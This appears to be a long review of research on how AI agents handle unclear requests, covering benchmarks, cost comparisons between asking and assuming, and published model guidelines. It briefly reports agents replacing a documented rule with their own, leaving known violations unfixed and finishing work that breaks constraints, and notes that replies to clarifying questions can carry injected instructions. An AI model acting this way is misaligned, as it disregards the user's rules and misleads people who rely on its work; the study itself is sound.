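On SWE-Bench Pro, a software-repair benchmark, GPT-5.2 asked for clarification in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and gained nothing, but it already solved 79% without help, more than any other model. The models may have done better on this benchmark because a code repository contains many clues to what a change should do. The test was also easier, since only 31 of its 100 variants were outcome-critical.

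### Finishing the work and keeping to its limits

An agent can finish a task and still break a rule that the user cares about. Huang and colleagues therefore scored task completion and rule-following separately in AM-BENCH. They ran five models on one complete version and six underspecified versions of each of 48 tasks, and nobody answered the agents' questions.

| Version of the task | Finished | Kept to the constraints | Both |
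|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents mostly left work unfinished when the goal or context was unclear, which a user would probably notice. Unclear constraints instead led to finished work that violated a constraint. When the constraints were missing, agents finished as often as they did with complete instructions, but every finished run violated at least one of the missing constraints.

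That 0% is a harsh measure of inference. In one scheduling task, the edit removes an instruction not to access certain material, but the scorer still fails an agent that accesses it. An agent could infer the missing rule only if convention covered it, as it arguably does for stored passwords. The result is better evidence that users need to state their limits than that agents reason badly about unstated ones.

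The low scores for missing goals need a different correction, because an agent that stops to ask a question is counted as not finishing the task. To estimate how agents would do if their questions were answered, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete version of the task. Success on missing goals rose from 12.5% to 36.6%, passing the 31.6% for ambiguous goals, but success on missing constraints reached only 3.2%. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the answer to one question supplies all the missing information.

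Performance on clear tasks was a poor guide to performance on vague ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success with complete instructions but came fourth and fifth out of five on the underspecified versions.

Huang and colleagues also ran every model in four *harnesses*, the software around a model that assembles its context and carries out its tool calls. Question rates varied more between harnesses (a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points) than between models (3.9). Almost all of the variation between harnesses came from NullClaw, where agents asked questions in 26.6% of underspecified runs. The rates in Codex, NanoBot and OpenClaw were all between 8.5% and 10.7%. A model's question rate may therefore not carry over from one harness to another, so teams have reason to test their agent in the harness it will actually use.

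### Metrics and periods in company filings

In *FinInteract*, Wang and colleagues gave agents a passage from a company filing that contained two defensible answers and let them ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions. GPT-5 gave the intended figure for 12.7% of the 63 questions about metric definition and 23.4% of the 94 about entity scope. It also got four of the temporal questions right (57.1%), but there were only seven. In a smaller trial, seven newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6, scored 26% to 42% on metric questions and 21% to 48% on entity questions.

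One metric question is about the growth rate of operating income at Workday, a software company. The answer is 126.8% under standard accounting rules and 26% on the company's adjusted basis. Nothing in the question or the passage favours either answer.

Five models could read the filings well enough to answer 90% to 95% of the questions correctly when Wang and colleagues supplied the intended reading. The dataset excludes questions whose intended reading is easy to infer, so the models' low scores without that help don't show that they infer badly. The researchers had a model try each candidate question ten times without the clarifying context, and dropped the question if two or more attempts produced the intended answer and reading.

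The conventional reading of a question is also often not the intended one. The five annotators who answered without the clarifying context chose the default answer 66% of the time and the intended one 34%, so an agent that reads the questions as most people do will get most of them wrong. When GPT-4o could search but not ask for clarification, it gave the intended answer to 12.1% of the questions and the default answer to 37.0%.

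Eleven of the 16 models did no better when they could ask the user than when they could only search. The questions they asked usually mentioned the right kind of gap but seldom focused on it, because they tended to confirm the time period instead. That habit may also explain why GPT-5 did relatively well on temporal questions. Some models also failed to use the replies. When GPT-4o could ask, 87% of its wrong answers were refusals to commit to a figure even after the user had replied.

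People also find the format difficult. Two annotators with financial training, who could ask one yes-or-no question per item, got 30% of 50 items right. At least half of the questions in the full set have four or more plausible readings, too many for one yes-or-no answer to separate.

### Requirements that users leave unsaid

Other tests forbid questions or make them unnecessary, and reward the agent for finding the answer itself. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 requests to a simulated iPhone. The agent can't ask questions, but each request has unstated requirements that it can discover by exploring the simulation.

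In one scenario, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods, one earbud each, to listen to a podcast. The phone is set to stereo, so each listener would hear only one channel, and the volume balance is set far to the right. Besides connecting the AirPods, the agent has to switch to mono sound, centre the balance and restart the podcast, which pauses when the sound mode changes. An agent that opens the audio settings will see the stereo and balance problems.

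The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios, followed by GPT-5 at 44.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 39.5%. No model passed more than half of the scenarios about irreversible harm, such as a request to delete old documents when some have no backup. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, so these figures are useful for ranking models but don't measure how often an agent overlooks something in daily use.

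The study also examined 156 runs in which the agent met some of the requirements and could have discovered the rest. Agents often acted on what they saw first, without checking the calendar, the connected devices or the accessibility settings. They turned on a main feature but not the settings it depended on, or changed a setting without considering whether the change should be temporary. Extended thinking raised the success rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by only about 1.5 percentage points.

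The AirPods scenario also shows a risk in rewarding agents for inferring intent. A user with hearing loss in one ear may have moved the balance to the right on purpose, but the scorer requires the agent to centre it. A careful agent would at least mention the change so the user could reverse it.

Looking up context helps an agent only when it can find relevant facts it doesn't already have. In *AURA*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions like "where is Lin Wei?", which may be about whether Lin Wei is free to talk. Their agent estimates the gap between the literal question and the likely need, then uses that estimate to limit how many facts it looks up. In a simulated town, this raised coverage of unstated needs by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. It made no difference in tests where the relevant facts were already in the prompt or where no tool could reach them.

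*π-BENCH* (2026) tests whether agents learn from earlier work with the same user. It simulates five professionals, such as a pharmacist and a law trainee, each of whom gives the agent 20 tasks in a shared set of files. The user's short requests leave out a total of 524 *hidden intents*, such as a file-naming convention from an earlier session. The agent can meet an intent without being told, or get it by asking a specific question. Otherwise the user eventually supplies it. These are the shares for five of the nine models:

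| Model | Met without asking | Learned by asking | Supplied by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 63% | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 11% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% | 8% | 47% |

Agents recovered around half or more of the hidden intents on their own, much better than the results on missing constraints or metric definitions. But the intents were designed to be recoverable, so the difference mainly shows that agents can use evidence when it exists. Asking contributed little for any model, and the better agents worked out more of the intents while asking about as much as the others.

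This difference may not show in the finished work. Kimi K2.5 met 62% of the tasks' checklist items, close to GPT-5.4's 66%, but its user had to explain far more.

### Instructions as evidence

Asking for clarification relies on the user knowing the answer, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* that users often don't. In their example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the user tells the agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that when a payment times out, it has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that follows the instruction literally will charge customers twice.

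A clarifying question might not prevent this, because the user hasn't seen the logs and doesn't know about the problem. The instruction reflects the user's partial and possibly mistaken understanding of the task, while the project determines what a working solution requires. Liu and colleagues conclude that an agent should treat the instruction as one piece of evidence about those requirements and look for the rest in the code, the records and its own experiments.

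In a study of 100 real conversations between programmers and coding agents, 56 began with an instruction that left out something that later proved necessary. Annotators judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. They also counted evidence from errors and results that appeared during the work, so an agent may not have been able to infer all of these requirements at the start. The annotators also knew what the user went on to ask for, which may have made the requirements seem easier to infer than they were.

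Liu and colleagues then built TiGanEval, which has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. Each task has five requirements that a program can check. The user's first instruction covers none of them in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in the rest, but the agent can discover all five from the project. The researchers compared three set-ups:

- *Literal*: the agent gets the partial instruction and a prompt to treat it as complete.
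- *Evidence*: the agent gets the same instruction and a prompt to treat it as evidence and investigate.
- *Complete*: the agent gets an instruction that states all five requirements.

If a submission fails, the simulated user reports a consequence, such as a customer paying twice for an order, and the agent can try again. The agent gets at most four submissions. Each cell shows the share of requirements met, then the share of tasks in which the agent met all five.

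| Model | Literal | Evidence, first submission | Evidence, fourth submission | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32% / 3% | 49% / 11% | 62% / 30% | 89% / 64% |
| Kimi K3 | 35% / 3% | 69% / 22% | 85% / 59% | 92% / 75% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 48% / 11% | 69% / 28% | 84% / 63% | 94% / 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 50% / 19% | 66% / 25% | 80% / 61% | 94% / 81% |

On the first submission, the eight strongest models' completion rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the complete one. Part of that gap arises because a task counts as complete only if the agent meets all five requirements. An agent that met each requirement independently 69% of the time would meet all five in only about 16% of tasks. The share of requirements met is more informative here, and by that measure agents infer a good deal. Prompting the models to investigate raised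 that share on the first submission by 16 to 34 points over literal execution, so they had some ability to infer requirements but didn't use it when told to take the instruction at face value.

After the user complained about a problem, these models fixed it by the next submission 37% to 59% of the time. They met at most 18% of the remaining requirements before the user mentioned them. In an audit of 100 failed attempts, the agent replaced a documented rule with one of its own in 25. In another 21, the agent ran a test that showed the violation but never fixed it. More planning didn't solve this. Kimi K3 completed 17% of the tasks when it had to write a plan first, compared with 22% when it didn't, and Liu and colleagues found that planning agents often stopped exploring too early.

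The argument is strongest for requirements that any reasonable owner would share, such as charging each customer once, and much weaker for preferences. TiGanEval includes only requirements of the first kind. If a manager asks which store did "best", sales records can't show whether the manager cares about revenue or profit, although an earlier report by the same manager might. An agent that reads too much into an instruction can also do work that nobody wanted. The scores don't measure how often this happened, because they count the requirements that agents met.

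### Telling convention, evidence and luck apart

A single correct answer doesn't reveal why the agent was right, but a tester can find out by changing the evidence and repeating the run. Take the request "Which store had the higher total gross sales last quarter?", with nobody to ask. The tester makes three versions of the agent's files. One has no reporting guide, one has a guide that defines fiscal quarters, and one has a guide that defines calendar quarters. Three invented agents run ten times on each version, and their figures show which quarter they used:

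| Agent | No guide | Fiscal guide | Calendar guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Calendar 10 times | Fiscal 10 times | Calendar 10 times |
| B | Calendar 10 times | Calendar 10 times | Calendar 10 times |
| C | Calendar 5, fiscal 5 | Calendar 6, fiscal 4 | Calendar 5, fiscal 5 |

Agent A follows the evidence and defaults to the calendar quarter when there is none. Agent B ignores the guide, so when given the calendar guide it is right only because its usual choice happens to match. Agent C picks at random. If the tester had used only the calendar guide, A and B would have looked equally good.

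To learn whether A and B's fallback is a real convention or just a tendency of the model, the tester has to ask the firm's managers what they mean by "last quarter", because repeated runs can't show this. If the managers are evenly split, an agent that always chooses the calendar quarter is right only by luck.

Ten runs are enough to tell a fixed choice from a random one, since an agent that picks at random between two readings has only about a 0.2% chance of choosing the same one all ten times.

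An agent's success rate on the clear tasks in the matched pairs shows roughly how often it would succeed on the ambiguous ones by guessing. An agent that succeeds on 80% of the clear tasks and picks at random between two readings should succeed on about 40% of the ambiguous ones, so a score of 40% would be no evidence that it can infer what the user meant.

*π-BENCH* removed the earlier sessions on which a task depended. The share of hidden intents that agents met or asked about then fell by an average of 9.5 percentage points across three agents, and GPT-5.4's fell from 78.5% to 64.9%. The agents were clearly using the earlier sessions, but they still met or asked about most of the hidden intents they had handled before. That remaining success must have come from the current files, general convention, questions or luck.

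Huang and colleagues' repeated runs also suggest a mixture, with the agent solving some tasks reliably and others only occasionally. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in 24.8% of its runs on the underspecified tasks. If every run had the same independent chance of success, the agent would have succeeded at least once in three runs on 57% of the tasks and all three times on 1.5%. If success depended only on the task, both figures would be 24.8%. The actual figures, 39.9% and 11.0%, fall between the two cases. The occasional successes include lucky guesses, but also successes on tasks that the agent understood but sometimes carried out badly. The same calculation on the complete versions of the tasks would show how much of the variation is unrelated to guessing.

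## Choosing whether to ask, assume or give several answers

An agent with an unclear request can work through five steps:

1. Look for the missing detail in the conversation, the files and the data.
2. Work out the result under each reading that remains. If every reading gives the same result, report it.
3. Get the user's confirmation before any action that is hard to undo, if there is real doubt about what they want.
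4. Otherwise, compare the cost of asking with the cost of acting on the likeliest reading and saying so. If there are only a few possible results and the user can easily choose between them, give them all.
5. If a question is worth its cost, ask the one most likely to change what the agent does, and ask it before starting work that depends on the answer.

### Look for the answer first

The first two steps require almost nothing of the user. An agent that has to find out which store did best last quarter can check whether the firm has a reporting guide and how the manager's earlier reports defined the quarter.

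OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that when a new message could either continue the subject or change it, the model should assume the earlier context still applies where that is plausible, using the time between messages as one clue. An analyst who asks for 2023 sales and, a minute later, for a comparison of East and West probably still wants 2023 figures. If the second request comes a week later, the analyst may want a different period.

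The agent should stop searching when no remaining source could contain the answer, for example when it needs to know which measure the manager prefers and only sales records are left.

An agent may also be unsure because the task is hard, which is no reason to question the user. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* describes a prompt that separates this kind of doubt from doubt about the request. At each step, the agent reports one score for its confidence in its next action and another for how incomplete the request seems. It asks the user only when the incompleteness score passes a threshold. For example, an agent looking for "a shirt" may have low confidence because many shirts look alike, in which case it should proceed carefully. If the user gave no size, it should ask.

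On household tasks, this raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for asking at the right times by an average of 73% over a method with a single confidence number. Half of the test tasks lacked a detail, so the same threshold could produce many needless questions in a workplace where most requests are clear.

The second step often makes a question unnecessary. If the manager has asked for average sales per order, North is the answer under every remaining reading, so the agent can name North without asking about the quarter.

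### Comparing the expected costs

Suppose that the readings do disagree, and the agent has picked the likeliest one. Let *p* be the chance that this reading is wrong, and take these invented costs in minutes of the user's time:

- A question costs 2 minutes, and the answer removes the doubt.
- A wrong answer that nobody catches costs 30 minutes.
- A wrong answer that the user catches straight away costs 3 minutes.
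- A stated assumption lets the user catch 80% of wrong answers. A silent one lets them catch none.

The expected time lost is 30*p* minutes with a silent assumption and *p* × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 30) = 8.4*p* minutes with a stated one. Asking the question takes 2 minutes whatever *p* is.

| Chance that the reading is wrong | Silent assumption | Stated assumption | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 0.42 | 2 |
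| 20% | 6 | 1.68 | 2 |
| 40% | 12 | 3.36 | 2 |

The agent should state its assumption and proceed when *p* is 20%, and ask when *p* is 40%. The two options have the same expected loss when 8.4*p* = 2, or *p* is about 24%. If the agent's only alternative to asking were to assume silently, it should ask whenever *p* exceeded 2 ÷ 30, or about 7%. An agent that states its assumptions therefore needs to ask much less often.

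The result depends heavily on the user catching 80% of errors. A manager who knows the business will probably notice "February to April" in an answer, but may not if the answer goes straight into a slide. Burying the assumption in a footnote also makes errors harder to catch. If the user catches only 30% of them, the expected time lost by stating an assumption is 21.9*p* minutes, or 4.38 minutes at a 20% chance of error, and the agent should ask instead.

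The time a question takes varies too. Two minutes is a reasonable estimate for a manager at their desk, but a question to someone in a meeting could hold up the work for an hour. With two possible readings, the likelier one is wrong at most half the time, so assuming it and saying so loses at most 4.2 minutes on average. If asking would take longer than that, the agent should never wait for the answer. It can send the question, carry on under a stated assumption and correct the work if the reply shows the assumption was wrong.

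The hardest number to estimate is *p*. A model's own estimate is not very reliable, but a team can check its logs to see how often users corrected a given assumption. If managers objected to the calendar quarter in 3 of 60 reports that clearly gave the dates, *p* is at least 5%, and somewhat higher if some managers missed the error. The calculation ignores the few seconds it takes to read a stated assumption, which matter only if *p* is tiny.

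### Actions that can't be undone

A wrong assumption wastes less time if the agent states it, because the user can correct it. But if the agent has already paid the wrong supplier, spotting the mistake doesn't bring the money back. A caught error then does as much harm as an uncaught one, so the expected loss is 30*p* minutes whether or not the agent states its assumption. With a 20% chance of error (*p* = 0.2), that is 6 minutes, compared with 2 for asking a question, so the agent should ask.

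Irreversible mistakes also tend to take longer to deal with. If a wrong payment takes a working day (480 minutes) to sort out, a two-minute question is worth asking whenever the chance of error is above 2 ÷ 480, or about 0.4%. The agent should still look for the answer first, then act without asking only if it is nearly certain.

Whether an agent should assume or ask can depend on how the answer will be used. If a manager only wants to know which store did best, the agent can answer and state which measure and quarter it assumed. If the manager has also asked it to announce the winner to all staff and pay the store's bonus, it should first confirm which measure and quarter decide the bonus.

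Often the agent can turn an irreversible action into a reversible one. It can save an email as a draft, move files to a temporary folder instead of deleting them, or list the payments it intends to make. The agent can then do most of the work before interrupting the user, who can review the details and approve everything at once. It also has to read the whole request before taking the first irreversible step. Otherwise it might cancel a traveller's flight and only then find that the rebooking instructions contradict each other.

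### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's published rules follow much the same logic. In the October 2025 version, a model that can't tell what the user wants should give "a robust answer or a safe guess" if it can, and state assumptions or ask questions "as appropriate". When the model acts as an agent, it should err on the side of caution by "minimizing expected irreversible costs". Because these are expected costs, the agent can take a small risk of a minor mistake but not of a serious one.

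OpenAI says the model should lean towards asking for confirmation before an action that could have bad consequences in three situations: the instruction seems at odds with what the user otherwise wants, the user may have made a slip such as leaving out a "not", or it is unclear where the instruction came from. The model's initiative also has a limit. When helping someone through a conflict with a colleague, it may suggest what to say but must never message the colleague on its own.

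OpenAI revised the document in August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists changes on matters such as false premises and the limits of a model's abilities, along with unspecified smaller edits, but does not mention unclear requests.

In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Askell and colleagues instruct the model to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". *Claude's new constitution* explains that Anthropic generally prefers principles to fixed rules because a model can apply rules badly in situations that nobody foresaw, although rules make it more predictable and easier to test. Anthropic keeps firm rules for some high-stakes behaviours.

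The difference is limited, because "as appropriate" also relies on the model's judgement. Neither phrase specifies whether "last quarter" means the fiscal or the calendar quarter, or how sure an agent must be before it answers. OpenAI's wording gives a tester more to check, such as whether the agent sought confirmation before a costly step. Anthropic's wording covers mistakes that questions don't prevent, such as responding to the store request with a plan to close the losing store. A company that wants a precise rule, such as confirming every payment above $500, should write it into the agent's instructions and enforce it in software.

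### Picking the question

Take the original store request again, with its eight readings equally likely. North wins five and South three, so an agent that names North is wrong 37.5% of the time. It can ask about one of the three choices:

| Question | Best guess after each reply | Chance of naming the wrong store |
|---|---|---|
| None | North | 37.5% |
| Gross or net sales? | Gross: North, wrong in 1 of 4 readings. Net: either store, wrong in 2 of 4 | 37.5% |
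| Calendar or fiscal quarter? | Calendar: North, wrong in 1 of 4. Fiscal: either store, wrong in 2 of 4 | 37.5% |
| Total or per order? | Total: South, wrong in 1 of 4. Per order: North, never wrong | 12.5% |

A question is useful only if at least one possible reply would change what the agent does. The questions about sales and the quarter concern real gaps, but neither reply would give the agent a reason to name South instead of North, so asking them doesn't lower the chance of a mistake.

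Choosing well matters less if the agent also states its assumptions. With the figures above, naming North silently takes an expected 11.25 minutes. Naming North and stating the reading takes 0.375 × 8.4 = 3.15 minutes. Asking "total or per order?" and then stating the remaining assumptions takes 2 + 0.125 × 8.4 = 3.05 minutes. For this request, stating the reading saves 8.1 minutes, and adding the best question saves only 0.1 more.

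The agent should also weight the readings by likelihood if it can. The manager probably means totals. If that is 80% likely and the other choices are evenly split, the agent should name South, and it would be wrong 40% of the time. Asking the same question would cut that to 20%, with 3.68 minutes lost in total, compared with 3.36 for stating an assumption without asking. Asking is now slightly worse because the agent can mostly predict the reply.

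If the manager replies "total", it is better to ask about the type of sales and the quarter together. North has the higher total only for gross sales in the calendar quarter, so asking about just one of the two leaves the chance of error at 25%. Asking "Do you mean gross sales for January to March?" identifies the right region, which is North if the manager says yes and South otherwise.

### When to give several answers

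An agent can cover all eight readings in two sentences: "South had higher total sales, except for gross sales from January to March, which were higher in North. North had higher sales per order on every measure." If the manager needs a minute to read that, it takes less time than any of the options above.

This works because the calculations are quick, the manager can recognise what they meant, and there are only two possible results. The number of results matters more than the number of readings. A table of all eight comparisons would be accurate, but the manager would have to find the pattern.

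Giving several answers is a bad choice if something other than a person uses the output. A program that expects one column of predictions can't choose between two, and an agent can't pay two suppliers and let the user pick. It is also wasteful if each answer takes an hour of work, or if there are twenty results with no simple pattern.

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions that help an agent label its answers. A label has to determine a single answer, so "North by sales" fails because sales could be gross or net. It also has to fit the original request, which rules out "North in 2024" for a question about last quarter. Labels that lead to the same answer count as one, so the agent can merge them.

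However, the agent may not know every interpretation. In an example from Tang and colleagues, the answer to "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" depends on whether the question means the 1967 or the 2016 film, and a model that knows only one film can give only one answer. Similarly, an agent that has never seen the firm's reporting guide could give two answers for the calendar quarter and none for the fiscal quarter, and the manager might think the list is complete.

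Tang and colleagues propose a way to check the answers a model can produce. The model lists possible answers, writes a fully specified question for each, and then answers each question several times from scratch. It keeps an answer only if the question written for it reliably produces that answer again. The method recovered the set of valid answers best in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. It can remove answers that the model can't support, but it can't add a reading that the model didn't list.

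### When to ask

A user's answer to a clarifying question is less useful if it arrives after the agent has done the work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spends 30 actions building a quarterly report before it finds out that the user meant fiscal quarters.

Under one proposed limit, a detail's value later in a task is at most its starting value multiplied by the share of the agent's actions so far that didn't depend on it. For example, a detail that would have raised the success rate by 40 percentage points at the start is worth at most 10 once three quarters of the actions have depended on it. The limit assumes that the agent can't undo those actions, which is too strict for much data work. Switching a finished report to fiscal quarters may only require changing two dates in a query and running it again.

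To measure the effect, Gulati and colleagues took 84 of Pu and colleagues' underspecified tasks and supplied the missing detail at a fixed point, whether or not the agent had noticed the gap. The agents couldn't ask questions. Each case is one model on one task, and the figures below show the share of cases in which at least one of three runs succeeded.

| Missing detail and benchmark | Never told | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Complete from the start |
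|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |
| Goal, TheAgentCompany | 12% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 20% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that agents need to learn the goal within the first 10% of a task, while a missing input, such as which file to use, can wait until about halfway. The first row fits this well, but it covers only 18 cases, so the fall from 78% to 50% is a difference of five cases. These tasks also take just 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark comes after the first or second action. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair software, learning the goal 70% of the way through still helped a great deal. On TheAgentCompany, the timing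 made no clear difference.

The paper also states that agents do worse with clarification in the second half of a task than with none. The clearest case in the table is a missing input on MCP-Atlas, clarified 90% of the way through the task, where the difference is about two of 28 cases. But on SWE-Bench Pro, agents that were given the missing goal, constraint or input did better than agents that never got it, no matter how late it came.

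Most metric, temporal and aggregation gaps count as constraints in this scheme. MCP-Atlas provides little evidence about them, because agents succeeded in only 12% of such cases even with complete instructions. On SWE-Bench Pro, the benefit of supplying a missing constraint fell from 25 percentage points at the start to 12 near the end.

Delay in supplying a missing detail also wasted work. In TheAgentCompany's simulated office tasks, when the detail arrived 10% of the way through a run, none of the agent's earlier actions were unnecessary compared with runs that had complete instructions. When it arrived 90% of the way through, about 22% of the earlier actions were unnecessary. That is an upper estimate, since it counts some exploration that may have been useful.

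In a separate trial on TheAgentCompany, three models could decide when to ask questions, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues consider this timing late for questions about goals, but getting information about goals earlier didn't help on this benchmark either.

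The safest policy is to look at the data, then ask before building anything that depends on the answer. An agent that notices a gap late should still ask, then recheck the steps that relied on its guess.

### How many questions to ask

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed details from reports of software faults. One model asked a simulated user questions about each report, all in one go, and a coding agent then tried to fix the fault. These are the results for 250 reports:

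| Who asked | Average number of questions | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI, a small model trained to ask | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, with the complete report | 0 | 41.6% |

The agent fixed 36.8% of the faults with CLARITI's three well-chosen questions and 35.6% with GPT-5's five. The difference is only three reports, so it is best to treat the two as equal. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe CLARITI's result as 88% of the performance with a complete report, but the agent would have fixed 22.4% of the faults without any questions. Incomplete reports lowered the score by 19.2 percentage points, and CLARITI's questions recovered 14.4 of those points, or 75%.

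An earlier version of CLARITI asked fewer questions, 1.5 on average, and the agent fixed 24.2% of the faults, barely more than with no questions. The versions differed in other ways, so this result doesn't establish that three questions is the right number, but it suggests that a limit of one would be too low for requests with several gaps.

Across the reports, success levelled off as the number of questions rose, and users could answer a smaller share of them. Reports that prompt many questions may be harder to act on, which would explain part of this pattern. But a question the user can't answer wastes their time, so the agent is right to drop it.

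A question counted as answerable if its answer was in the original report but not in the edited one. Fewer than four in ten of the questions met that standard, even for GPT-5 and CLARITI. Real users may know more than they wrote down, or less. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared answerable and unanswerable questions and found four differences, all fairly small:

| Advice | Answerable | Unanswerable |
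|---|---|---|
| Ask for things the user has | "Share the stack trace" | "What is the middleware execution order?" |
| Ask for a specific value | "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" |
| Ask for a small amount | "Provide a 10-line script demonstrating this" | "Describe your entire architecture" |
| Ask for something the user can do or see | "Run pytest -v and share output" | "What would happen if you refactored?" |

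A stack trace lists the steps a program was carrying out when it failed, and pytest is a tool for running software tests. The equivalent for a store manager is to ask which report they usually use, not which date column the agent should filter on, because the manager can open the report and look.

The study also estimated which missing details mattered most. Information about the error ranked first, though the margins of uncertainty overlapped. Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that the details people most often leave out aren't the ones that matter most, but their figures conflict. In the text, the expected behaviour is missing from 65% of unclear reports and error information from 33%, while in the table the percentages are reversed. If the table is correct, the most commonly missing detail is also the one that ranked first.

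### When assuming works better

Telling an agent to ask whenever a request is ambiguous reduces wrong guesses but also produces many poor questions. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects. A simulated user had a short list of preferences and revealed one only if the agent asked about it or got it wrong. If the agent asked about anything else, the user told it to use its best judgement.

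They counted three faults: wrong assumptions, questions that the user had already answered or heard, and irrelevant questions. An irrelevant question counts for less while many readings remain open. With two equally sensible readings, for example, one counts as half a fault before the user has settled the matter and as a whole fault afterwards. The table shows GPT-5.4's average faults per conversation under three prompts, on database questions from AMBROSIA and chart requests from nvBench 2.0:

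| Task and prompt | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions, weighted | Conversations with no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, no guidance | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 36.0% |
| Database, ask if ambiguous | 0.34 | 0.99 | 1.64 | 17.4% |
| Database, tuned prompt | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 44.8% |
| Charts, no guidance | 1.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 19.9% |
| Charts, ask if ambiguous | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 29.6% |
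| Charts, tuned prompt | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 32.0% |

The plain instruction to ask halved the share of faultless conversations on database questions but raised it on charts. The tuned prompt, which Dutta and colleagues wrote by having a coding assistant review 600 conversations for recurring mistakes, did best on both. Most conversations still contained a fault, and the prompt may do less well outside the three benchmarks it was tuned on.

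The measure counts a wrong assumption and a needless question as equally bad. That is reasonable inside the test, where the simulated user corrects every wrong assumption. A real user would miss some, and by the figures used earlier, one missed error is as bad as fifteen questions. A team whose users rarely check the agent's work should therefore accept more needless questions than these scores suggest. Every request in the test was ambiguous, so the results don't show how often an agent with the tuned prompt would interrupt someone whose request was clear.

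Dutta and colleagues list mistakes that help show when an agent should proceed without asking. Agents asked "sum, average, or count?" when the request already implied the answer, sought confirmation when they had correctly guessed the user's meaning, and reopened choices the user had settled. In each case the agent could have stated its interpretation and continued.

Agents also made mistakes by assuming too readily. They chose the most famous person or film when the user meant another, and ignored limits such as "as of 2017". Assuming a common default is reasonable only if nothing in the request suggests otherwise.

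Dutta and colleagues accept any reasonable assumption about details that aren't on the user's list of preferences. For example, a manager who wants to know which store did best probably doesn't care whether the agent rounds to the nearest dollar.

### Wording the question or assumption

The same question or assumption can be easy or hard to use, depending on how the agent words it. These versions are for the store request:

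| | Bad | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Could you clarify what you mean by 'best'?" | "Should I compare the stores by total sales or by average sale per order? South probably leads on totals, and North leads per order." |
| Stated assumption | "I made some reasonable assumptions about the period and metric." | "South did best, with $112,000 in sales after refunds from February to April, against $75,000 for North. I used your fiscal quarter and total sales. Per order, North was ahead." |

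The bad question leaves the manager to work out what the agent is stuck on, while the good one offers two options in ordinary words and shows why the choice matters. If the manager may be slow to reply, the agent can add what it will do in the meantime, such as "I'll use totals unless you tell me otherwise."

The bad assumption shows that there was a choice but gives the manager nothing to check. In the good version, the dates and the phrase "after refunds" let the manager notice a mistake without knowing any accounting terms. Its last sentence mentions only the alternative that would change the winner.

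A question can be specific without being useful. In Gulati and colleagues' trial, GPT-5.2 asked specific questions, such as "Should I use the FY25 Q1 data or the calendar year Q1?", while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked broader ones. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 3% of its sessions and Claude in 11%, but the models differ in too many other ways for this to show that specific questions are worse.

Siegel (2026) warns in *When AI Agents Ask, Attackers Can Answer* that replies to an agent's clarifying questions can carry untrusted instructions. The agent should therefore use a reply only to settle the point it asked about.

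## Reducing wrong assumptions through shared definitions and training

Firms and developers can both reduce wrong assumptions before a request arrives. A firm can write down what its terms mean, which leaves the agent fewer gaps to fill. A developer can also train the model to ask better questions about the gaps that remain.

### What a shared definition contains

A semantic layer is a maintained set of definitions that ties business terms to exact calculations. The agent looks up a term before it writes a query. The two-store firm might write these entries:

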